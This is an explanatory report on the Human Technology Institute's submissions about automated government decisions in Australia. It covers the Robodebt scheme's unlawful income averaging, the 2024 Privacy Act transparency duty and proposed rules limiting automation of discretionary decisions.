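# The Human Technology Institute on automated government decisions, Robodebt and Privacy Act reform in Australia

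## What went wrong in Robodebt, and what did the Human Technology Institute take from it?

The Human Technology Institute (HTI), a policy and research institute at the University of Technology Sydney, advises Australian governments on regulating artificial intelligence and automation. Since 2023 it has argued that federal agencies need binding rules for decisions that computers make or shape. Its co-director, Edward Santow, writes its submissions on the subject with Sarah Sacher and Sophie Farthing. Santow was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner when a court found the welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt unlawful in November 2019. In a response reproduced in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019), he warned against a "make fast and break things" approach to services that vulnerable people depend on.

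Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a computer system to make a decision or materially shape one. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) includes everything from fixed rules to machine learning, and borrows its test of what is "material" from the Australian Human Rights Commission. Automation has probably shaped a decision if a computer generates a key figure that an official relies on, but probably hasn't if the computer only displays the file. Robodebt falls well inside that definition. Between 2015 and 2019, the federal government used it to claim about $1.75 billion from roughly half a million people for debts that had no basis in law.

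### How averaging produced false debts

The payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which recipients reported themselves. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had only the total an employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, spread the ATO total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the person's own reports. It could check payments from years earlier because the agencies still had the old tax data.

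Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job, and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows $26,000. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then looks as if she failed to report $13,000 of income while on benefits, and when the department recalculates her benefits to include that income, she appears to owe a debt. Averaging also understates her pay in the first 13 fortnights, but that doesn't cancel out the error, because she received no benefits then and there is nothing to credit back to her.

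The department then asked the person to explain the discrepancy. If the person did not explain it adequately, the department treated the averaged figure as true and began recovering the money from future benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Deanna Amato, a local government worker who became the test case, had received Austudy, a student payment, between April and June 2012. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019), filed by her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, describes what followed. In March 2018 the department demanded $2,924.28 plus a penalty of about 10 per cent. That was more than the $2,882.20 in Austudy she had received for those months, because the calculation included a fortnight for which she got no payment. She learned of the debt only in January 2019, when she found that her tax refund of $1,709.87 had gone towards it. Centrelink had sent eight letters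 to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). It used its legal powers to get her actual earnings from her employer and bank only after she sued, and then put the overpayment at $1.48.

Robodebt did not use artificial intelligence. Anton van den Hengel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Adelaide, told LSJ, a legal magazine, that the technology "was just computers", automating "a really bad decision" that people had made. He is right about the technology, as anybody could do the sum on paper. But the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A Centrelink officer who opened Amato's file would have seen her fortnightly reports. The automated process set those reports aside, and at its 2017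 peak it produced 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

### How many people, and how much money

Published figures for the scheme's reach differ, mostly because they count different things. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first class action settlement, states that the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites the Royal Commission for 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with $1.751 billion to repay or write off. There are more debts than people because one person could have several. The gap between 433,000 and 526,000 people is harder to explain. The court counted debts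 based on averaging and left out people whose debts came from income details they had supplied themselves, so a count of everyone with a debt under the scheme would be larger. But the two dollar totals nearly match, which suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. The Greens' figure of 453,000 may be a misstatement of the court's number.

A much larger figure, about 1.15 million, counts reviews rather than people. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the federal government's formal reply to the Royal Commission, lists the reviews that make up this total under the programme's three successive versions. Ministers used these numbers to show that most of the activity came after early 2017, by which time, the Commission found, it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The same document dates the scheme's end to mid-2020,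 while the courts date it to November 2019, when the department running the scheme stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

The government expected its 2015 package of welfare integrity measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, according to the Greens' summary of the Royal Commission's findings, the scheme cost a net $565 million. That figure predates a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of $112 million from 2021. Justice Beach approved the second settlement in June 2026 in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Carney's larger total of $2.4 billion adds the settlements to the debts repaid or written off, so it is a better measure of the size of the reversal than of the cost to the budget. Justice Beach also wrote of many documented cases of people whose deaths were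 connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement allows claims by those close to them who became psychiatrically ill as a result.

### The legal ground, and HTI's shorthand for it

Australian law offers two main ways to contest a government decision. In merits review, a more senior official or a tribunal considers the matter afresh and can substitute the correct or preferable decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful. People challenged Robodebt debts in both ways. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which did merits review, rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in numerous cases, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method.

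Amato's case brought the question of lawfulness before the Federal Court. The government conceded before the hearing, and Justice Davies made orders by consent on 27 November 2019, so no judge ruled on contested argument. The orders still included reasons, and a report stored in the AI Incident Database quotes the key passages. They state that there was "no probative material" to show that the average reflected what Amato had actually earned, and that the conclusion that she owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". Under the Social Security Act 1991, an overpayment is a debt only if the person was not entitled to the money. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, and an annual total is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight.

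Justice Murphy made the point general in 2021. He declared a debt decision invalid where four things were true:

- the payment depended on fortnightly income;
- the Commonwealth assumed that the person had earned more than they reported;
- it relied solely on ATO data, without evidence of steady earnings or anything else to support the assumption;
- it reached the assumption by averaging.

The third condition matters, because it leaves open the use of an average that other evidence supports.

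The Royal Commission gave a similar account of the law and also identified who knew about the legal problem. In extracts that Justice Beach reproduced, the Commission found that in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that payments under the Act depended on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal would need new legislation. By March the draft for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required.

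HTI says, in shorthand, that Robodebt was unlawful because it shifted the burden of proof onto the people it accused. Sacher and Santow draw the general rule that automated decision-making should not "effectively reverse the burden of proof". This accurately describes what it was like to receive one of these debts, but it is a loose statement of the legal ground. Amato's lawyers did argue that the reversal was unlawful, but in their written submissions it followed from the first defect, the use of averaged data. Because that data proved nothing about any particular fortnight, they argued, the program in effect left people to prove their own entitlement. The government conceded on the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the tax refund. Neither the reported passages of Justice Davies's orders nor Justice Murphy's declaration mentions a burden of proof.

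Like HTI, Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, counts the reversed onus as part of the illegality. He lists it alongside the averaging and the lack of probative evidence, but supports the list mainly with his own earlier article, and cites the Amato orders for the finding of irrationality. The distinction between who bears the burden of proof and what counts as evidence matters when drafting a new law, because an agency could accept the burden in full and then try to discharge it with a worthless number. A rule about burdens would not prevent that unless it also defined what counts as evidence.

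### What the Royal Commission asked for, and what the government accepted

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, reported on 7 July 2023. Two of its recommendations deal directly with automated decision-making (ADM). Under Recommendation 17.1, the Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Commission wanted people affected by ADM to have a clear path to review. It also wanted departmental websites to disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works, and agencies to let independent experts examine their algorithms and business rules (the instructions a system applies, such as "divide the annual total by 26"). Under Recommendation 17.2, the Commonwealth should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit ADM's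 technical workings and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

In November 2023 the government accepted both recommendations, but its detailed commitments were weaker than full acceptance implies. On 17.1, it undertook to "consider opportunities for legislative reform", including review pathways and enough transparency to allow independent scrutiny, but did not promise to release business rules or algorithms. On 17.2, it promised "appropriate oversight" of automation and said it would consider setting up a body to provide it or expanding an existing one.

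Strictly, this was a full acceptance, since the Commission had only asked the government to consider these things. But earlier in the same document, the government said it "has committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for ADM. The response can therefore be read as a promise either to legislate or only to consider legislating. The Attorney-General's Department later ran a public consultation, described in its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, to inform how the government would carry out recommendation 17.1.

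A new statute may not prevent another Robodebt. The scheme was already illegal, officials had been told so, and it still ran for more than four years. Holmes wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on "the will of the government of the day", which a statute cannot supply. But a statute could make concealment harder. The proposal got through Cabinet in a form that didn't mention averaging, and the debt letters didn't explain it. If the department had been required to publish its business rules in 2015, welfare lawyers could have spotted the flaw quickly.

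### HTI's reading in November 2023

HTI published its view on 28 November, in *HTI welcomes the Albanese Government's commitment to address significant policy failures* (2023). It welcomed the government's acceptance of recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, which it described as "establishing a legal framework" and "empowering" a body to monitor and audit. Its description of the legal framework matched the firmer of the government's two statements. Its description of the audit body was generous, and did not mention that the government, while promising oversight, had agreed only to consider giving a body the job. HTI's reservations were mild. It said that the accepted recommendations would "go some way" towards accountability, that reform was urgent, and that the government should fold the findings into a co-ordinated programme of AI regulation.

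The commentary also drew lessons under headings on transparency, accountability and human rights. It said people should know when AI is used in a decision about them and get enough information to challenge it. HTI pointed out that the Robodebt letters gave no basis for the debts, so recipients could not tell whether the debts were wrong. This argument is persuasive for people who received a letter, but more information would not have helped Amato, who never saw hers. Her case depended on the department's failure to check her earnings before it took the money.

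On accountability, HTI blamed failures of internal and external oversight and asked for continuous monitoring and clear means of redress. The tribunal's ignored decisions are stronger evidence of these failures than anything in the commentary. On human rights, HTI wanted agencies to assess a technology's effects on people, and to consult them, before introducing it.

Much of the commentary concerns AI, although Robodebt used none. It was reasonable for HTI to look ahead to systems that agencies were starting to adopt, but a law that applied only to AI would not have covered Robodebt. Sacher and Santow avoided this problem in January 2025 by asking for a framework that covered simple rules-based systems as well as machine learning.

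## What do the 2024 Privacy Act amendments require, and what did the institute say was missing?

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 governs how federal agencies, and most businesses with an annual turnover above $3 million, handle personal information. Its main rules are the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). In February 2023, five months before the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the Attorney-General released a review of the Act with three proposals on automated decisions. Under proposal 19.1, privacy policies would set out the personal information used in "substantially automated" decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights. Proposal 19.2 would add to the Act indicators of which decisions have such an effect. Proposal 19.3 would give people a right to request meaningful information about how these decisions are made.

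HTI supported all three. Its response that March, *Submission to the Privacy Act Review Report consultation* (Farthing, Perry and Santow, 2023), also asked for two clarifications. HTI wanted "substantially automated" to include cases where a system produces an inference, prediction or recommendation and a human then makes the final decision. It also wanted privacy policies to name the types of decision as well as the types of data, which would help people use the new right in 19.3.

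The resulting bill received royal assent in December 2024, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). It gave HTI both clarifications in substance, but left out the right to request information.

### The duty, element by element

The new duty is in APPs 1.7 to 1.9 and begins on 10 December 2026. It covers decisions made from that date, however old the system or the data behind them, according to the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025). (The OAIC, or Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, is the privacy regulator.) An organisation must add information to its privacy policy if three conditions hold:

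- it has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to "do a thing that is substantially and directly related to making" one;
- the program uses personal information about the individual;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

"Computer program" has its ordinary meaning. Under the OAIC's current guidance, *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, the term covers fixed rules, machine learning, chatbots and even word-processing tools. A spreadsheet with automated formulas can count too, according to a fact sheet the OAIC issued in September, cited in HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. So the amendments would not have excluded Robodebt just because its arithmetic was simple.

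The link between program and decision is harder to judge. "Substantially" means that the program's output is a key factor in the human's decision, and "directly" means that it has a direct connection with that decision. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a consultation paper from May, gives examples using Microsoft Excel. The duty applies if a formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline and staff rely on the score to decide whom to answer first, but not if the formula only works out a caller's age from a date of birth. According to the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the duty also does not apply where Excel merely adds numbers.

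Robodebt's averages were a key factor on any reading, because they became the basis of debts. A department running the scheme might have tried to rely on that last example, since dividing an annual total by 26 is no harder than adding up a column, but the examples depend on how the resulting number is used.

The duty still applies when a person signs off on the result. In one OAIC example, a scholarship panel receives a computer's ranking of applicants and is free to ignore it, but the duty applies because the panel considers the ranking. In another, staff at an online marketplace can reverse a program's decision to suspend a seller but rarely do. The OAIC looks at how heavily people rely on the output, how likely they are to override it, whether they can see the reasons for it, and how deeply the program is built into their work. This is close to what HTI asked for in 2023.

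The words "arranged for" put the duty on the organisation that uses the program to make its decisions, even if a contractor runs the software. For Robodebt, that organisation would have been the Department of Human Services. The tax office supplied the income data but did not use it to decide who owed a welfare debt.

The Act's examples of decisions with a relevant effect include granting or refusing a statutory benefit, affecting someone's rights under a contract, and affecting access to a significant service. Both favourable and harmful decisions count, as does a failure to decide. The effect must be more than trivial, and it can depend on the person. The OAIC gives the example of a rideshare company suspending a customer's account, which would be a nuisance to most people but serious for someone who relies on the service to reach medical appointments. Raising a welfare debt is not among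 the Act's examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and a demand for thousands of dollars from someone on a low income would clearly qualify.

If all the conditions hold, APP 1.8 requires the privacy policy to state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds for which they do something substantially and directly related to the decision. The organisation may group similar decisions and leave out commercial-in-confidence information, which the OAIC limits to material whose release could harm the organisation's commercial interests.

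### What a Robodebt recipient would have learned

If the duty had applied in 2017, the department's privacy policy might have contained a sentence such as "We use computer programs to compare your reported income with tax records and to identify and raise debts." It would also have listed income, employment and payment history among the data used. That would probably have been enough to comply with APP 1.8.

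The woman who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would learn from the policy, if she found it, that the department used tax records and computers to raise debts. She would not learn whether a program had decided her own case, because the policy describes kinds of decisions rather than individual cases. She also wouldn't learn that the program had averaged her income, because the Act requires the department to disclose what data goes into the program but not the calculation.

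She would get little help in contesting the debt either. Every privacy policy must already explain how to complain about a breach of the privacy principles, but that complaint would be about how her information was handled. To have the debt cancelled, she would need merits review or a court. The OAIC expects organisations to present the new information in a way that helps people challenge a decision, which goes further than the list in APP 1.8. But a policy could meet that expectation by mentioning the right of review, without revealing the error that would give her a reason to use it.

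The department also would not have had to send her the policy. According to the OAIC's consultation paper, the federal duty gives people no right to contest a decision or request information about it, and creates no obligation to notify them. The paper contrasts this duty with a Western Australian law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Public bodies covered by that law must notify people of significant automated decisions that use their personal information, explain on request how the automation works, and let them ask for human intervention. Those rules would have helped the woman in the example far more, but a state law of this kind does not govern Centrelink.

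The best argument for the federal duty is that other people read privacy policies. The OAIC expects the disclosures to help people decide when to use their rights under other laws, including discrimination law and freedom of information. A welfare lawyer who read that the department was using tax records to check fortnightly payments would have had good reason to ask how. This might have mattered in the scheme's first months. Once clients brought in their debt notices, lawyers could work out the averaging, and the department continued even after tribunals ruled against it.

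Even this benefit depends on agencies publishing what they should. Freedom of information law already requires federal agencies to publish operational information, and in October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. Another two were probably using automation without disclosing it in their operational information. The OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 were using it. Some of them may never have used their powers, but a member of the public would have had no way to find out.

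The new duty is backed by stronger enforcement because the 2024 Act added APP 1.7 to section 13K of the Privacy Act, which attaches civil penalties to specific breaches. On 3 December 2026, a week before the duty was due to begin, OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time under its new powers.

### HTI's criticisms of the bill

In September 2024, the Human Technology Institute (HTI) called the bill a "first step". Santow welcomed the new right to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, and HTI supported a planned privacy code for children online. But HTI complained that the bill contained only 20 per cent of the more than 100 reforms the government had committed to.

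That figure makes the bill look less extensive than other accounts did. *New privacy laws introduced to Parliament* (Furse and Saunders, 2024) said the bill covered 23 of the 25 legislative proposals that the government had marked "agreed". Both counts can be right, since 23 is roughly a fifth of 100-odd. HTI's larger total evidently includes proposals that the government had accepted less firmly. HTI also dated the commitment to February 2023, when the review came out, but the government did not respond until that September.

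HTI's main objection was to what it called "sham consent", where people give up their privacy because they have to click "I consent" to reach an important service. To address this, the review had proposed requiring organisations to collect, use and disclose personal information in ways that were fair and reasonable in the circumstances. HTI wanted this requirement in the bill, along with special rules for high-risk technologies such as facial recognition. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) to the Senate inquiry also listed the missing fair and reasonable test among its concerns, as well as the continuing exemption for small businesses.

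In its September statement, HTI didn't mention automated decisions or object that the bill had dropped the right to request meaningful information, which HTI had supported 18 months earlier. In its October submission to the Senate inquiry, HTI again welcomed the bill as a first step and called for much more, according to the summary in its *Please see our recent policy submissions*.

The missing right would have helped someone with a Robodebt more than anything in APP 1.8, because a meaningful answer to "how do you calculate these debts?" would have had to mention averaging. It is not entirely clear how much the right would have covered. Proposal 19.3 referred to how decisions "are made", so an agency might have given a general description instead of explaining the person's own case. A general description would have been enough for Robodebt, since the flaw was the same in every file, but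 the person would still have had to ask for it.

### Would the missing reforms have restrained Robodebt?

Robodebt relied on old personal information as well as faulty calculations. If the agencies had destroyed their old tax data sooner, the department could have checked far fewer past payments against averaged income.

The new duty would not have made them do so. It applies to old data as well as new, but only requires disclosure. An existing rule, APP 11, requires organisations to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need, but it exempts Commonwealth records, which contain most of what a federal agency holds.

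Consent would not have protected people either. The department did not rely on consent to obtain their tax records, and someone who needs income support is in no position to bargain over data. The fair and reasonable test is more relevant because it concerns how an organisation uses information. Farthing and colleagues supported it in 2023, arguing that people should not bear the burden of ensuring that their information "is not used against them". That argument fits Robodebt well. It is hard to see how the department could have fairly or reasonably used an annual total to accuse someone of misreporting a particular fortnight when it had the power to get the actual payslips.

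Whether the test would have bound the department depends on the test's exceptions. Government agencies can often cite a statute that authorises them to share data, so a test that exempted every authorised use would restrain a bank more than a welfare agency. Farthing and colleagues wanted the factors for judging fairness set out in the Act or the regulator's guidance, not only in a bill's explanatory material. They did not discuss how the test should treat data-matching between agencies.

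HTI also supported compulsory privacy impact assessments, written studies of a project's privacy risks, for any high-risk activity. The review proposed that the public would see an assessment only after the OAIC had requested it. HTI wanted all of them in a public online database. Under that rule, in 2015 the department would have had to publish an account of its plans for the tax data before it sent out the letters. An honest account would have shown that the department intended to compare annual totals with fortnightly reports. But the draft for Cabinet omitted averaging, and an assessment by the same officials might have omitted it too.

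### The case against heavier duties

Business groups have mostly argued for a narrower or lighter duty. In its response to the OAIC's consultation, the Governance Institute (2026) asked the regulator to limit "computer program" to software that can "think, act or learn autonomously or on behalf of humans". It reasoned that this would focus organisations on critical decisions that lack human oversight. The argument has some merit, because a duty that covers ordinary spreadsheets could fill privacy policies with unnecessary entries. But the wording would also have made it unclear whether the duty covered a fixed formula like Robodebt's. The OAIC kept the broad definition and relied on the other conditions to exclude trivial uses.

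BSA, which represents software companies, told the OAIC that transparency should be meaningful to individuals while preserving innovation, security and intellectual property. The exclusion for commercial-in-confidence information partly addresses that concern. The concern is weaker for government agencies, since a welfare department has no competitors, but it could still arise when an agency buys software from a company that wants to keep its methods secret.

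In 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, proposed letting businesses meet their privacy obligations by achieving set outcomes instead of following prescriptive rules. The proposal appeared in the interim report of its inquiry into data and digital technology. The change could lower compliance costs, particularly where notices and consent forms do little to protect privacy. HTI's complaint about sham consent partly supports this argument.

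The Human Technology Institute (HTI) replied in September 2025 with a submission on the Commission's estimates of how much AI could add to productivity, its plan for regulating AI and its privacy proposals. HTI's *Our recent policy submissions* summarises the submission as arguing for regulation that gives proportionate attention to AI's opportunities and harms. The two positions partly overlap, because a fair and reasonable test is itself a standard about results. They would differ on whether such a standard should replace specific duties or be added to them. Robodebt is a reason to add it, because a department that had convinced itself the scheme was legal could also have convinced itself that the outcome was fair. A duty to publish the formula would have left it less room to do so.

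### The second round

The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 [Provisions]* (2024) describes the 2024 Act as a "first tranche" of reform. HTI had called for a bill containing the remaining commitments within six months of the next federal election. The election was in May 2025, and the deadline passed that November without such a bill. The OAIC's September 2026 guidance still describes a duty to disclose in a privacy policy, but no right to request information about a decision.

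Regulation of automated government decisions may not have to wait for a second privacy bill. By July 2026 the federal government was moving to regulate them separately, with the Attorney-General leading the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

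## What rules did the institute propose for automated government decisions?

HTI proposed its own rules in a submission by Sacher and Santow, dated 28 January 2025, which made 22 recommendations. The submission responded to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation on an ADM framework, the general law that the Robodebt Royal Commission had asked the government to consider. The department mostly asked what safeguards an automated system should have. Sacher and Santow argued that it had skipped the more basic question of when the government should automate a decision at all.

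### Which decisions the rules would cover

The framework would apply if automation was a "material factor" in a decision and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Automation would be material if it calculated a figure that an official relies on, but probably not if it only displayed the file. Cases where a program chooses which documents appear first are harder to classify, and under HTI's proposal the answer would depend on context.

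HTI's proposed rules would also cover some "administrative actions", which are official steps that fall short of a decision. For example, a risk-profiling program may lead officials to investigate someone, or a score may determine how closely an employment service monitors a job seeker. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations, a private provider can give a person demerit points that nobody can review. The person may then learn by automated text message that their payment has been suspended. A law limited to formal decisions might not cover the demerit points that led to the suspension.

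In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled income support under this scheme, according to a later HTI submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). Some of the most severe penalties were nevertheless due to resume in late October 2026, more than two years after the department began suspending them, according to *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026).

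HTI opposed exemptions for whole classes of agency, such as national security organisations. An agency seeking an exemption would have to apply to an independent adjudicator, who would consider each application on its merits, much as a judge considers a warrant application. If security agencies objected that describing a system to outsiders would compromise it, the hearings could be closed. HTI didn't say who would hear the applications or whether an agency could run the system while it waited for a decision.

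### When the government should not automate

Under HTI's proposal, a system would be inappropriate for government use if it:

- has an unjustified effect on human rights, especially privacy;
- is likely to be unlawful or to produce unlawful results;
- automates discretion or unduly influences it, except in exceptional circumstances;
- makes decisions less accurate, either overall or for particular groups;
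- cannot be guaranteed to apply the law consistently and foreseeably;
- cannot produce both a plain English and a technical explanation of its results;
- is likely to do significant harm to liberal democracy or to public confidence in government.

Robodebt fails on lawfulness and accuracy, but it might have passed a test of consistency alone because it applied the same wrong calculation to everyone. The last condition is the vaguest, since an accurate and lawful system could fail it by being unpopular. The required guarantee is also strict if taken literally, as no agency could guarantee that its human staff apply the law consistently. HTI's additional rules for AI are easier to test. An agency would have to show that the system follows the legislation before and during use, and that its results for the same inputs don't get worse. The system would also have to give reasons or enable an official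 to give them.

Agencies would check these points through a mandatory assurance process before adopting a system. HTI modelled the process on the AI Assessment Framework, which New South Wales has used since March 2022. Agencies there assess a project's risks, put named officers in charge of managing them, and refer high-risk systems to a committee of independent experts. HTI's version would cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and would include independent approval. HTI describes the state committee as giving feedback and recommendations.

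HTI also wanted agencies to obtain legal advice at key stages and keep records of it. In-house lawyers had identified the legal problem with Robodebt before it began, so an approval body that read their advice would have had good reason to stop the scheme. HTI did not expressly say that the reviewers could demand to see such advice.

All this would take time and money, and HTI gave no estimate of how much. Its main answer was to scale the safeguards to the risk and to combine the process with the checks then planned for AI. Delay also harms people waiting for a payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman told the same consultation, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), that well-designed systems could improve the quality and efficiency of services. The AIIA, an industry association, likewise stressed efficiency and accuracy in its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making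 by Government Consultation Paper* (2025), but called the consultation a "critical chance" to act on the Royal Commission's recommendations. The independent MP Kate Chaney later proposed a mandatory framework with "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements" in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026). The compliance burden would depend largely on how many low-stakes systems had to go through the full process.

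### The 46 provisions that already let computers decide

Parliament has often authorised automation one Act at a time, through computer-delegation provisions, which let a computer program make a decision that an Act gives to an official. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a journalist's list from July 2017 of 29 such provisions across 11 agencies. By 2024 the Attorney-General's Department counted 46.

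The provisions differ widely. One in social security law simply allows the department's head to use computer programs to make decisions. Under the Export Control Act, an official can replace a computer's decision if they conclude it is wrong. The Migration Act allows this only if the program malfunctioned and the new decision is more favourable to the applicant. A person's chance of getting an official to correct a mistake can therefore depend on which Act the computer was applying.

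HTI wanted an audit of all 46 provisions. It said each should identify the decisions it covers, the human responsible for them and the safeguards that apply. It also said the government should explain to Parliament why the delegation is appropriate before proposing a new provision. The audit is among HTI's more practical proposals, because the government could do it without waiting for a general law. But permission to use a computer does not make the computer's calculation lawful, so better provisions would not by themselves prevent another Robodebt.

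### Could an automated decision escape the courts?

HTI also saw a possible gap in judicial review, created by the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the ATO to waive the interest. An ATO officer typed some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter that the officer did not read before it went out. In the letter, the ATO agreed to accept $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The ATO later told him he still owed interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of it.

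Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the rest, so the ATO could not decide the matter again. He lost by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision generally involves a conclusion reached through a mental process, and then an outward act that expresses it. They agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But the officer had not reached any conclusion about waiving the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. The High Court refused to hear an appeal.

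The Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 lets people challenge federal "decisions" in court. If a decision requires a mental process, an agency could argue that a refusal produced entirely by a computer is not a decision and so cannot be reviewed under the Act. Sacher and Santow called this "perverse", because automated decisions are no more likely to be correct than human ones and agencies could automate to avoid scrutiny.

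The judgment gives that argument less support than HTI suggested. The computer had only filled in a letter and had made no decision about the interest. The majority called the circumstances "quite unusual" and accepted that their general test might not suit every issue. They also found that earlier cases on what the 1977 Act covers were of limited help. Pintarich wanted to hold the ATO to a computer-generated letter, whereas someone refused a benefit by a computer would want a court to set the refusal aside. Robodebt also reached the courts despite being automated. The risk is probably greatest where an agency automates decisions without a provision that treats the computer's output as an official's decision.

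Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought similar disputes would become more common as agencies automated. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the act as a decision.

HTI proposed amending the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 and other laws so that automation would not be a reason to find that no decision had been made. An agency could then no longer win by arguing only that a computer had done the work. The change might not have helped Pintarich, who lost because nobody had reached a conclusion about his interest charges. Writing Justice Kerr's test into the law would cover both situations.

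### Why HTI would leave discretion to people

A discretionary decision requires someone to weigh circumstances or form a judgment. Brennan and colleagues explain how such decisions differ from others using two versions of an imaginary benefit. In the first, anyone listed as an Australian citizen on a particular database qualifies. A computer can check the list at least as accurately as a clerk. In the second, the person must also be someone who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, which can't be looked up in a database. An official might have to consider savings, debts, insecure work and whether relatives could help. A program with a fixed income limit would check only income, and might refuse someone just above the limit whose rent had doubled.

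HTI wanted legislation to set a general rule that agencies should not automate any discretionary part of a decision. The rule would also restrict tools that only advise officials, because officials may rely on them too much or have little practical freedom to depart from their advice. HTI wanted a person to exercise the discretion in the initial decision, since few people seek review and the harm may already have happened by then. Someone escaping family violence, for example, might need a waiver or a faster decision that a standard process would not offer.

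HTI allowed some exceptions. A program could remind an official to consider special criteria for an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander applicant, as long as it did not narrow the official's choice. After a disaster, an agency might automate emergency payments that had narrow, objective criteria, if the system favoured granting them and people could ask for a human review. In 2025 HTI proposed allowing automated discretion only in exceptional circumstances and with a human rights justification, but in 2026 it instead proposed allowing it for the "clear and unambiguous benefit" of the person affected. An agency could apply the 2026 test by letting a program approve claims and send every possible refusal to an official.

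The argument rests partly on what AI can do, and HTI's wording on this has changed. In January 2025, Sacher and Santow wrote that AI systems "are not capable" of freshly assessing the individual merits of a case. In May 2026, Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI systems are "rarely capable" of a nuanced assessment of individual circumstances. Both versions add "no matter how sophisticated the system", which doesn't fit the newer claim well, because if some systems can make such an assessment, sophistication presumably matters.

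The 2025 claim was too strong. It cites a 2022 article, and the description of AI as finding patterns in existing data fits a risk score better than a current language model. These models can read a claimant's letter and medical reports and discuss how they bear on a legal criterion, even when the combination of facts is unusual. Whether they do this reliably enough to decide benefit claims needs to be tested, for instance by comparing their decisions with those of officials and tribunals on the same files. Neither submission reports such a comparison, so even "rarely" is an estimate without supporting figures.

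If an Act gives a discretion to an official, the official has to exercise it. A program that leaves the official no genuine choice is inconsistent with the Act, as the New South Wales Ombudsman warned in a passage that HTI quotes. This legal argument applies however good the program is. But Parliament can change who holds the power, as the government proposed for disability support in 2026. Once an Act clearly lets a computer exercise discretion, HTI has to argue that Parliament should not have allowed it. That argument depends on evidence about accuracy and on whether people are owed a decision from someone who can answer for it.

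### What a person affected would be entitled to

HTI would require agencies to tell people when automation had materially shaped a decision about them. The notice would explain how to challenge the decision. Agencies would also have to explain the decision's legal and factual basis in plain language, without being asked. Anyone with a legal right to reasons could then request a technical explanation that an expert could check.

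It may be difficult to give reasons for decisions made with some systems. Sacher and Santow quote the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, who observed in 2020 that designers usually try to explain how a system works, which is different from justifying its result in one person's case. HTI proposed that an agency should not use AI for a decision if neither the system nor an official can give reasons for it.

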